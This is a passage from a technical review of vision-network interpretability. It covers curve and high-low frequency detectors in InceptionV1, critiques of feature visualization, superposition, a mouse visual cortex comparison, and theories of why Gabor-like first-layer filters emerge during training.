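Feature visualization starts from random noise. A program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats this many times. For a first-layer filter, that direction is always given by the filter's weights, so the noise gradually turns into a picture of the filter. For a deeper unit, the direction depends on the current image because the image determines which ReLUs in between are active.

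Without restrictions, the program often produces noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but that people can't interpret. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes the usual remedies. The program adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of individual pixels, which helps suppress fine noise. It also crops or disturbs the image at each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes remain.

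For the curve detectors, the result was always an image of curves, usually with contrasting colours on either side and the short perpendicular lines of the combing effect. The team also optimised several images at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. If a unit responded about equally to curves and to something else, some of these images should have shown the other thing, but all of them showed curves.

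This supports causality, because the program was given no information about clocks or wheels and, apart from the effects of the remedies, changed the noise only in ways that increased the activation. But it covers only the most extreme responses. A unit could behave differently at moderate activations, or respond weakly to a second kind of image, so the team also tested the units with photographs.

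### Unit 3b:379 on ImageNet

Some of the tests required hours of manual work, so the team ran them on one unit, number 379 in mixed3b (3b:379). Its value before the ReLU averaged about −200 over the ImageNet photographs and was positive in only 11 percent of cases.

The team sampled images from the full range of activations. The highest activations came from curves like those in the optimised images, and weakly positive activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

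Many of the most activating photographs showed clocks. To check that the unit was responding to the rim of the clock, the team calculated how much each unit in mixed3a contributed to the result, by multiplying its activation by its weight. They then used feature visualization to draw the combination of mixed3a units that had contributed most, and the drawings showed curves. (This again leaves out the ReLU in the 1×1 step.)

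Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated images. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each interval of 100 activation units, so strong responses were well represented. The labels separated clearly by activation, with curves highest and opposing curves lowest.

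Strong responses are very rare, however. When the team weighted the labels by how often each activation level occurs, most images labelled as curves had activated the unit weakly or not at all. Even a small rate of labelling error could cause this, even if the unit detected curves reliably. Suppose that 1,000 patches in a million activate the unit strongly and all of them are curves, while 890,000 don't activate it and contain none. A person who mistakes 1 percent of the inactive patches for curves adds 8,900 false ones, nearly nine times the number of real ones. For this reason the team did not report what share of all curves the unit detects.

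They instead measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average output. An activation level's contribution is the level multiplied by its probability, a · p(a), so a response of 600 counts as much as six responses of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total.

The unit's strongest responses are nearly all to curves, but they supply only a small part of its total output, which is why that figure may seem low. Above zero, the probability of a response falls roughly exponentially with its size. In an exact exponential distribution, the proportion of responses that exceed t times the average is e^(−t), and their share of the total output is (1 + t)e^(−t). For t = 3, the strongest 5 percent of responses supply 20 percent of the output. Responses below twice the average supply 59 percent, and these are the responses to images in which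 people find it hardest to tell whether there is a curve.

The team attributed the other 45 percent to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. In many images labelled as unrelated, the drawings of contributing units revealed faint curves, and Cammarata reported that afterimages from looking at hundreds of curves made it hard to tell subtle curves from illusions, so the team called the unit a superhuman curve detector in such cases. This argument is partly circular, because the largest weights into 3b:379 come from line and early curve detectors. A drawing of whatever contributed most will therefore tend to contain curves whether or not a person would find one in the photograph. A second labeller could have estimated the error rate, but only one person, a member of the team, labelled the images. The data are therefore compatible with the team's explanation,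 with weak responses to straight edges of the right orientation, and with a minor second function.

### Drawn curves and angles

Photographs aren't labelled with the radius or orientation of their curves, so the team drew curves and varied both systematically. The best drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above the units' average on ImageNet, and had about the same orientation and curvature as the optimised images. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference.

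The drawings are better evidence for causality than the photographs, because the curve is the only thing in them that could cause the response. They also support generality, since the units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. The units responded to tighter curves over a wider range of orientations, as one would expect, because a tight curve contains more directions. An arc 60 pixels long turns through 57 degrees at a radius of 60 pixels and 115 degrees at a radius of 30, so the tighter arc is more likely to include a stretch that matches the detector.

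The same measurements showed that changes in orientation or radius that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and found the same problem as early as the Gabor units of conv2d1. The broad pattern of responses is therefore general, but individual curves can be exceptions. The drawings varied only these two properties, and the team suspected that changing individual pixels would expose worse failures.

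Curve detectors also respond somewhat to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, so they might respond to any shape with a suitably oriented edge. The team tested this with angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when the angle looks most like the curve. The team then rounded off the corner in steps. The strongest response increased at every step, so the unit responds to roundness and not only to two edges in the right places. The test doesn't cover every possible shape, but angles are the control most likely to activate a detector that merely adds up edges.

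Testing with drawings alone can mislead. In such a test, unit 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the team classed it as a detector of tilted circles.

### Rotation and the gaps in the family

To test whether the ten curve detectors are rotated versions of one another, the team took photographs that strongly activated one detector, rotated them in small steps and recorded the responses of all ten. Each detector's response rose and fell in a bell shape around a preferred orientation, and as one detector's response faded, the next one's grew. This shows that the detectors respond to the same feature at different orientations, even in photographs full of other detail.

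The coverage is uneven, though, with two large gaps at the top of the plot of responses by orientation and smaller ones at the bottom. The team explained them partly by double curve detectors, separate units that each respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill the gaps. The full circle is covered only if these units are counted, and a response from one of them doesn't show which of its two curves is present. Gorton later used combinations of neurons and the same kind of drawn curves to identify single-orientation features in these gaps.

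The study of the ten units, about one in a thousand of the network's neurons, took months, though the team had expected it to take about a week. They argued that optimised images and a few photographs are usually enough to grasp the main function of a family of units, and that they had understood the curve detectors at first glance. But that first impression can be trusted here because months of further tests supported it. Most other units have not been tested this way, and Szegedy and colleagues had shown that coherent-looking photographs can be found for random directions too.

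### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

A neuron's purity can't be assumed, because many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated features. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately, so the unit isn't responding to something that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and consider them a major obstacle to interpreting circuits. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between features.

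Olah and colleagues found a unit in mixed4c that detects cars. Windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom excite it. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, and no equally pure car unit remains. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons.

A small invented example shows how a later layer can still separate the features. Let neuron A respond to one breed of dog, neuron B to another, and both of them to cars. Three units in the next layer can then compute

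breed 1 = max(0, A − B)
breed 2 = max(0, B − A)
car = max(0, A + B − 1)

A dog of the first breed gives A = 1 and B = 0, so only the first unit responds. A car gives A = B = 1, so only the third unit responds. In this way, two neurons represent three features. The scheme fails if both breeds appear at the same place, because the third unit then responds as it would to a car, so it works best for things that rarely occur together.

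Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, re-examined 3b:379 with this problem in mind. For each ImageNet validation image, they added up the positive and negative contributions from the preceding layer separately. Recording only the total would hide the difference between an image with 5 units of each and a blank wall with none. They confirmed that the most exciting and most inhibiting images contain curves of opposing orientations. Some images with large positive and negative contributions had an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting one elsewhere, which fits the original account. In others, both contributions came from the same place, and these images were harder to interpret.

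Superposition may explain the difficult images for 3b:379. In the example above, an image of a car with no dog sends +1 and −1 to the unit for the first breed, and the two contributions only cancel interference. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a toy model but did not show that it occurs in 3b:379's difficult images. Their results support the unit's main function, but its purity remains less certain than causality.

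### Doubts about feature visualization

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show anything. They trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the images that arise during optimisation, and it was 99.49 percent accurate. They then built a unit that passed on a feather signal for photographs and a doughnut signal for optimised images. On photographs the unit detects feathers, but its visualization shows a doughnut. When they shuffled the visualizations of InceptionV1's entire last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

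The group's second experiment is more relevant to the curve detectors, because nobody had tampered with them. It compared how each layer of the ordinary InceptionV1 responds to photographs of a category and to the image optimised for that category. On the group's scale, 1 means the responses are as similar as those to two photographs of the same category, and 0 means they are as similar as those to photographs of different categories. The optimised images scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the network, so an optimised image of a cat and a photograph of a cat activate the cat unit through different processing in the earlier layers.

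They also proved that the images with the highest and lowest activations do not, in general, determine how a unit responds to other images. Two units can have the same extremes and respond differently to every image in between. This holds even for a linear filter if each pixel can range from 0 to 1. The image that activates the filter most then has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, which reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes. If the sum of squared pixel values is fixed instead, as in the first section, that image is proportional to the weights. A picture of a first-layer filter is therefore informative because researchers already know that the filter is linear, which they do not know about a unit in mixed3b.

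Geirhos and colleagues recommended using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis. Their experiment weakens the argument that optimised images establish causality, but it does not show that the curve images are misleading. It tested units for whole categories, and curve detectors have far fewer layers before them in which optimised and natural images could be processed along different routes. Responses to the drawn curves are now better evidence of causality, since they were measured directly over a range of inputs.

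Others have since tried to repair the method. *Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph instead of noise and penalises changes that move the activations in an intermediate layer far from those of the original. The network processed the resulting images much as it processes photographs, and on average the images resembled photographs of the category even more closely than those photographs resembled each other. Some of this similarity is due to the penalty, which directly favours natural activations.

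*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) sorts the activations in each channel by size and makes them match the sorted activations from real images, instead of maximising the activation. This discourages the repeated patterns common in older visualizations, and people found the results easier to understand. For a unit inside the network, however, the real images are the patches that activate it most, so the visualization is no longer an independent check on those patches.

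The choice of image also matters. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model of brain responses. The image that produced the highest activation for a face area was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing among several runs by eye, which helps readers recognise the feature but gives the chooser's expectations more influence over which image is shown.

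### High-low frequency detectors, which nobody expected

A person who expects curves may see them too readily. The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a are a useful comparison because Olah's team did not expect them and at first found them confusing. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these units, which respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other.

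The team tested high-low frequency detectors much as it had tested the curve detectors. Images optimised to activate these units kept the contrast in texture even when the optimisation also rewarded variety. The photographs that activated them most included a microphone's metal mesh against a blurred background and the brushed metal of a music player next to its screen. Some showed no boundary between objects, so the units do not simply detect object boundaries. The team also drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, varying the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle.

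The team also tested the two kinds of input mentioned in the previous section. It used a matrix factorisation to split the connections from conv2d2 into two groups of input units, then showed each group drawings with a single frequency. One group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. One input unit did not quite fit this scheme. It detects texture contrast at a particular orientation, but it contributed like any other detector of fine texture.

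Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries, often regardless of which side has the finer texture. So the team identified a feature it had not predicted, explained how the network computes it and found a plausible use for it. This is better evidence for the general approach than the curve detectors are, although texture contrast is still fairly easy to describe and draw. Neither family shows that the approach would work for a unit whose feature is hard to describe and draw.

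### A possible counterpart in the mouse

Some neuroscientists had told Olah's team that high-low frequency detectors might also exist in animals. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if biologists found a previously unknown feature after it had been seen in artificial networks, this would be extremely strong evidence that features recur across very different systems. Curve detectors couldn't provide such evidence because biologists had already found them.

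In February 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported neurons that fit the description fairly well. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of neurons at a time and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. With this model they generated 20 images per neuron that were as different from each other as possible, each with a predicted response of at least 85 percent of the maximum. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75 percent as strongly as they did to the single best image, somewhat below the prediction but far above the response to control images.

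For many neurons, the images divided the receptive field into two parts, one that always contained the same pattern and one that could contain any section of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues called this bipartite invariance. Images with one fixed part and one variable part produced 86 percent of the response to the original set, compared with 31 percent for images that were variable throughout. In about 77 percent of the neurons, the variable part had the finer pattern.

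To find out what such neurons might be useful for, the group took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes. In the model, 99.1 percent of the neurons preferred an image that included a boundary. The preferred boundary was a difference in stripe width alone for 39.2 percent, in orientation alone for 21.6 percent, and in both for 38.3 percent. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred uniform stripes. The group's Andreas Tolias said in a University of Göttingen statement that differences in texture or spatial frequency are the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background.

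Ding and colleagues write that these neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors. The mouse neurons differ in that their coarse side requires a particular pattern, whereas the coarse inputs in InceptionV1 respond to low frequencies fairly generally. The comparison is based on descriptions of the two systems rather than a test of both with the same images. The bird experiment was also done in the model rather than in the animals. The two lines of research were not wholly separate, since co-author Sophia Sanborn had earlier discussed links to neuroscience with Olah's team.

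Still, the mouse study did not set out to find this feature, and its main finding held up in living animals. This partly supports the suggestion made in 2020. It is not known whether monkeys or people have similar neurons, and Ding and colleagues note that the primary visual cortex of primates is organised differently in important ways.

### The same features in other networks

Olah and colleagues' broadest claim, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They showed optimised images of similar curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four convolutional networks of quite different design, and showed high-low frequency detectors from the same four. They also reported seeing some of these features in networks trained on the Places365 scene photographs, and finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they had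 examined carefully.

They described this evidence as anecdotal. A few matching pictures do not show how many units someone searched to find them, or whether each network has a complete family. Different features can also produce similar pictures, or even highly correlated activations. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often respond to the same photographs. A rigorous test would characterise the feature separately in many networks and then check whether the weights that build it are similar too.

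*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives some evidence that the units recur across networks. They appear at similar depths in AlexNet, InceptionV4, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV1, between 29 and 33 percent of the way through. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and another version of Inception, the same factorisation again separated the inputs into a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group with nearly opposite weights. In AlexNet trained on scenes, the team found only some candidates, facing three directions.

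All of these networks are convolutional and learned from photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the search to a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Tests with drawn curves found features in its second layer that each respond to one orientation and together cover all orientations. Curve detectors therefore do not depend on a convolutional design, although training on photographs may still be a common cause.

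How far universality holds affects what kind of research is worthwhile. Olah and colleagues suggested that if it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for any new network. If it is mostly false, each network needs its own study, and researchers would learn little about InceptionV1's successors from months of work on ten of its units. They could still continue, but would have to concentrate on the few networks that matter most to society.

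## 2022–2026: why training produces these filters

Training adjusts a classifier's weights only to make its labels more accurate, so it is not obvious why edge filters appear in the first layer. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Rhea Chowers and Yair Weiss tested whether these filters appear because they are the best first step towards recognising objects, and found evidence against this explanation.

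### Comparing whole layers

Li and colleagues had compared first layers unit by unit, which counts two filters as different if only their phases differ. Chowers and Weiss instead measured how sensitive a whole layer is to each kind of pattern. They ran PCA on small patches of the training images, which gives a list of waves u₁, u₂ and so on, roughly from coarse to fine. For a layer with K filters, the sensitivity eᵢ to the i-th wave is given by

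eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ·uᵢ)²

The list of all the eᵢ is the layer's energy profile. Random filters have a nearly flat profile. After training, the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low for very coarse and very fine waves.

The table gives correlations between pairs of profiles. The networks are VGG11, a plain stack of layers with 3×3 filters, and ResNet18, which adds shortcuts between layers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and CelebA contains faces.

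| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 from different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG11 with true and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The third row is surprising because the profile came out nearly the same even when the network was trained on random labels. Such a network can only memorise which image has which label, and no set of filters can be especially good for recognising categories that don't exist.

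Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. The deeper networks performed about as well as fully trained ones. In contrast, Yosinski and colleagues' AlexNet-style networks lost accuracy when the first layer was random. Filter size may explain the difference. A 3×3 colour patch has 27 values, and VGG's first layer describes it with 64 numbers. Even if the ReLU sets half of them to zero, 32 remain, which is usually enough to recover the patch. An 11×11 colour patch has 363 values, and AlexNet's 96 filters can't preserve them all, so the choice of filters matters more. Chowers and Weiss's result therefore shows only that some networks don't need trained first-layer filters.

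If neither the meaning of the labels nor the need for accuracy determines the profile, the remaining possible causes are the image statistics and how gradient descent changes the weights.

### A formula for a network without ReLUs

To see how these two could produce the profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a network simple enough to solve. It has one convolutional layer and no ReLU, and its output is the average response over all positions. Gradient descent reduces the squared error. If the initial weights are very small, the sensitivity to wave i after t steps is proportional to

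(1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ² is the variance of wave i in the training patches. In photographs, coarse waves have much higher variance than fine ones.

Suppose a coarse wave has λ = 10 and a fine one has λ = 1, so their variances are 100 and 1, and η is 0.005. At each step, the term in the inner brackets is 0.5 for the coarse wave and 0.995 for the fine one. The last two columns show the sensitivity multiplied by λ, which is the typical size of the layer's response to each wave.

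| Step | Sensitivity, coarse | Sensitivity, fine | Response, coarse | Response, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.049 | 1.00 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.394 | 1.00 | 0.394 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.993 | 1.00 | 0.993 |

After one step, the layer is ten times as sensitive to the coarse wave as to the fine one. After 1,000 steps, it is about ten times as sensitive to the fine wave, which offsets that wave's lower strength in the input. The responses to the two waves are then equal, so the layer whitens its input. With more steps, the layer also equalizes its responses to waves of lower and lower variance.

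Real training stops before whitening is complete, which is why the profile peaks in the middle. At step 100, a wave with a variance of 2.5 has a sensitivity of 0.45, higher than either wave in the table. Sensitivity to coarser waves has already reached its low final value, and sensitivity to finer waves has not had time to grow.

The labels enter the calculation through their correlation with the waves. Chowers and Weiss assume that no single wave is systematically related to the label, and the correlations measured in CIFAR-10 and a ten-category part of ImageNet were close to zero. In any finite set of images, small chance correlations remain, with a typical size proportional to λᵢ. These are enough to start the weights growing, so true and random labels have the same effect.

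They also deliberately broke the assumption by relabelling the CIFAR-10 images according to how strongly the 15th wave was present. The correlation between the resulting profile and the one for random labels fell to about zero. This is good evidence that the formula holds for the stated reason and not merely because it has a flexible shape.

The formula also fits ordinary networks with ReLUs. Chowers and Weiss kept the learning rate fixed and adjusted only the number of steps. The correlation between the predicted and measured profiles averaged 0.90 for five ImageNet networks, 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with about 0.1 for random filters. The trained layers only partly whitened their input. Colour values ten pixels apart have a correlation above 0.5 in the original images, and the trained layers reduced this to about 0.2 in their output. Random filters hardly changed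 the correlation.

### What the energy profile leaves open

Two sets of eight filters on a row of eight pixels can have exactly the same flat energy profile even when one set is as local as possible and the other is not local at all. In the first set, each filter reads a single pixel. In the second, each filter is a wave across the whole row, and the waves are orthogonal and scaled to unit norm.

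The sum Σₖ (wₖ·u)² is the squared length of the layer's list of responses to a wave u. Mixing the filters by a rotation rotates that list without changing its length. The profile therefore determines how sensitive the whole layer is to each wave, but not how that sensitivity is divided among the filters. A layer that whitens photographs could consist of Gabor filters, round spots or waves that fill the whole patch.

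The linear network in fact gets the individual filters wrong. Since its output depends only on the average filter, gradient descent changes all the filters by the same amount at every step:

wₖ(t) = w̄(t) + wₖ(0)

Here w̄ is the average filter, which starts at zero. With small initial weights, the layer ends up with near-copies of one filter, but a real first layer has filters in many orientations. The formula matches the total sensitivity of real layers but doesn't describe how their filters divide it.

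Networks trained on small images give another reason not to equate a typical profile with Gabor filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that first-layer filters trained on CIFAR-10 had patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes. On a measure of how strongly one frequency dominates a filter, filters from ordinary training scored 1.99 and random filters scored 1.73, with standard deviations of about 0.5. Much of Chowers and Weiss's evidence for consistent profiles also comes from CIFAR-10, though from other networks.

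### Why symmetry leads to waves

Another approach starts from the changes a network should ignore. For example, a good classifier should give the same answer when a cat moves to the left. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a network with this kind of invariance must have weights that are waves.

The argument is short for a filter on a ring of n pixels, where anything that moves off one end returns at the other. If shifting the image does not change the output, shifting the filter does not change it either. The theorem covers networks in which two filters of equal length can give the same output only if one is the other multiplied by a complex number c of size 1. It follows that

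w(x + 1) = c·w(x), and so w(x) = cˣ·w(0)

All the weights have the same magnitude, and their real parts form a wave. With eight pixels and c = i, for example, the real parts are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0.

This explains the wave in a Gabor filter but rules out the envelope, because a filter that fades towards its ends has weights of different sizes. Marchetti and colleagues also distinguish waves that fill the whole input, which appear in networks whose task wraps around, such as arithmetic on a clock face, from the localised versions usually found in early vision layers. The condition on c is also stricter than a convolutional layer requires, because the layer applies each filter at every position whether or not the filter matches its own shifted copy.

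Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, reached a similar result for contrastive learning, a common way of training without labels. This method randomly alters each image and trains the network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. They studied a network with one convolutional layer, a nonlinear step, an average over all positions and a final weighted sum. For images whose statistics are the same at every position and for several simple alterations, they proved that the best first-layer filters are waves and that the whole network partly whitens its input. Removing redundancy favours waves that are weak in the images, while resisting noise favours strong ones, so the network is most sensitive to frequencies in between.

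Training such networks with 256 filters of 11 by 11 pixels did produce waves that filled the whole window, whether the training images were photographs, random noise or pictures of overlapping shapes. So a convolutional layer's limited window does not by itself explain why Gabor filters fade out before they reach the window's border.

The network's design contributes to this result. If the network squares each response and then averages over the whole image, its output depends only on how strong each wave is, not on how the waves line up to form edges, so it has no information about edges to learn from.

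The exception in Torralba and Weiss's experiments came with the stronger alterations that practitioners normally use, including crops of varying size and shape and more complex colour changes. With these, the filters became much more localised. The theory does not cover these alterations. Torralba and Weiss suggest that localised filters make it easier to give similar outputs to the two versions of an image, but do not prove it.

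The work also helps explain colour filters, the other common kind in the first layer. Removing the correlations between red, green and blue in photographs leaves roughly one grey channel, one that contrasts red with green and one that contrasts blue with yellow. With simple alterations, each filter trained on colour photographs responded to only one of these three channels. AlexNet's division into grey edge filters and colour filters fits this pattern, although it learned from labels.

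### How non-Gaussian images produce localised weights

Pixel covariances alone cannot explain why the filters are local, for the same reason that PCA produces waves. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) showed experimentally what else is needed. They made 28-by-28-pixel images by passing each pixel of smooth Gaussian noise through a function that levels off at both ends. Increasing the contrast before this step pushes most pixels to one of two extremes, which creates patches with sharp borders. A network with 100 hidden units learned to distinguish images with small patches from images with patches twice as large.

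Each hidden unit had a separate weight for every pixel, so nothing in the design favoured local filters. After training, about half the units had weights concentrated in one small region, and the others had wave-like weights. Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the same network on Gaussian pictures with identical covariances but no sharp borders. It was almost as accurate, but all of its units had wave-like weights. The two sets of pictures differ only in their higher-order statistics, so this is good evidence that these statistics cause the local filters.

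To measure locality, they used the inverse participation ratio,

Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

which is 1 if a single weight is nonzero and 1/784 if all 784 weights are equally large. Early in training, the ratio stayed low, and a network trained on the Gaussian pictures did equally well on the sharp ones. Later, its performance on the sharp pictures fell behind, at about the time when the weights in the network trained on them became local. So the network first learned from covariances and only then from borders.

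In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) looked for the exact property of the images that makes weights local. Their condition concerns the excess kurtosis of single pixels, which is 0 for a Gaussian distribution. A pixel that is always 1 or −1 has an average fourth power of 1, so its excess kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest possible. Pixels that are usually near zero and occasionally very large have positive excess kurtosis.

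Their inputs were rows of pixels with three properties:

1. Distant pixels are almost independent.
2. The statistics are the same at every position.
3. Each row is as likely as its negative.

One unit with a ReLU had to output 1 for rows in which neighbouring pixels stay similar over longer distances and 0 for the rest. Early in training, the weight at position i changes at a rate proportional to

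φ(aᵢ) − [(C₀ + C₁)w]ᵢ

C₀ and C₁ are the covariances of the two classes, and aᵢ is the correlation between pixel i and the unit's weighted sum for rows of the second class, which has the longer correlations. The subtracted term depends only on covariances and keeps the weights from growing without limit. Any tendency towards locality comes from φ, whose form depends on the distribution of single-pixel values.

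For Gaussian pixels, φ is linear, with φ(a) = 0.80a. If the correlation is 0.9 at one position and 0.3 at another, φ is 0.72 and 0.24, so the ratio stays at 3. For pixels that are always 1 or −1, φ is 0.96 and 0.25, a ratio of 3.9. The weight at the position with the stronger correlation therefore grows relative to the other at every step, and the weights concentrate around that position. For pixels with positive excess kurtosis, φ curves the other way and reduces the differences between positions.

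Lufkin and colleagues therefore claim that sufficiently negative excess kurtosis makes the unit's weights local and that sufficiently positive excess kurtosis prevents this. They could not derive the exact threshold, because that would require solving the equation in general. In simulations from 30 random starts, the inverse participation ratio was close to 1 for negative excess kurtosis and close to zero for positive, with two ways of generating the pixels. The equation also predicted exactly where on the row the weights would gather in 26 of 28 runs.

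The condition also held fairly well in networks with ten units and a fixed second layer. Their weights were local at an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and were waves at 3.28. When the second layer could also learn, some units had wave-like weights even at −1.17.

Training on non-Gaussian images isn't enough to produce Gabor-like filters. Multiplying each Gaussian row by its own random contrast makes every weighted sum of the pixels non-Gaussian, with kurtosis that can even be infinite. But no direction stands out from the others, and the rows contain no sharp borders. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the covariances, the unit's weights settle into a wave for all such inputs. In three simulations, the final weights differed from a perfect wave by 4 to 10 percent.

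Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain Gabor filters. The learned weights form a simple bump, with no preferred orientation or phase. When they preprocessed the inputs with filters that had a positive centre and negative surroundings, like those of retinal cells, the weights developed separate positive and negative regions, but they could not analyse this case. All their inputs were artificial, so it is unclear whether pixels in photographs meet the condition.

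The artificial models show that higher-order statistics can make weights local, but the sign of the kurtosis also suggests that the filters in AlexNet may become local by a different route. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, the excess kurtosis of the units' weighted sums became negative as the weights became local. In images made of two extreme values, a local filter mostly covers one extreme or the other, so its output clusters around two values. The outputs of an edge filter on photographs have positive excess kurtosis. ICA produces local filters whether the excess kurtosis is negative or positive, because it accepts any departure from a Gaussian distribution.

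### When Gabor filters form during training

In their 2025 work on ICA, Ricci and colleagues measured this quantity in three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet. They applied the first-layer filters to ImageNet patches and averaged the excess kurtosis of the weighted sums. The average started near zero, rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. Snapshots of AlexNet's filters show rough Gabor shapes forming during this rise and sharpening over the rest of training.

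This is direct evidence that gradient descent moves the first layer towards the strongly non-Gaussian directions that ICA finds. It does not show that non-Gaussianity causes the filters to form, because any process that produced edge filters would raise the kurtosis of their outputs on photographs.

If networks do find these directions by gradient descent, they find them surprisingly fast. Ricci and colleagues calculated how many samples various methods need to find a single non-Gaussian direction in d-dimensional data, after whitening has removed any information from the covariances. The last column ignores constants and logarithms and uses d = 121, the number of pixels in an 11-by-11 grey patch.

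| Method | Samples needed | For d = 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with unlimited computing time | d | 121 |
| Any efficient method | d² | 15,000 |
| Gradient descent on a smoothed objective | d² | 15,000 |
| Ordinary gradient descent | d³ | 1.8 million |
| FastICA, the most popular ICA program | d⁴ | 214 million |

Ordinary gradient descent is slow because the objective is almost flat at the start. A random filter's overlap α with the hidden direction is about 1/√d, or 0.09 for d = 121. With the covariances removed, the objective depends on α⁴, which is about 0.00007. Smoothing averages the objective over distant weights, where the signal is stronger, but reaching d² also requires a measure of non-Gaussianity that suits the data.

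FastICA needed fewer samples to learn from photographs than the theory suggests. On ImageNet patches, it made no progress with 2d samples but did with 2d². Ricci and colleagues attribute this success to the strong non-Gaussianity of photographs, and found that chance fluctuations in samples of this size may also have helped.

Part of the answer may be that networks, unlike ICA, usually receive unwhitened photographs. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) separated an image into its component waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position in the image, not the phase of a Gabor filter). The amplitudes determine the covariances, and the phases determine where the waves line up to form edges.

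They trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on patches that combined the amplitudes of one fabric with the phases of the other. Each mixed patch was labelled as the fabric that supplied its amplitudes. At first the network did as well on the mixed patches as on unmixed ones. Later it did worse on them, so it had begun to use the phases too. Ingrosso and Goldt had also seen a network use amplitudes first and phases later, with artificial images.

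The amplitudes also affected how quickly the network learned the phases. When Ricci, Merger and Goldt set all amplitudes to 1, learning started much later. When they instead gave both fabrics the amplitudes of cotton, learning started sooner, even though the amplitudes no longer helped to tell the fabrics apart. Similar experiments with ResNet18 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 gave the same result, so the effect is not limited to small networks or textures.

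Their explanation also involves the flat objective. If a wave that carries useful phase information has variance λ, the signal at the start is proportional to λ²α⁴, where α⁴ is about 1/N² in N dimensions. The signal is therefore about 1/N² when λ = 1, but about 1/N when λ = √N, which is much easier to detect. For equal amplitudes, they proved that gradient descent needs roughly N³ samples. For amplitudes like those of photographs, they conjecture, but have not fully proved, that only slightly more than N samples are enough to start learning. The hidden directions in this model are waves across the whole input, so the model helps explain why networks learn from edges so quickly, but not why their filters are local.

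### How far the theories reach

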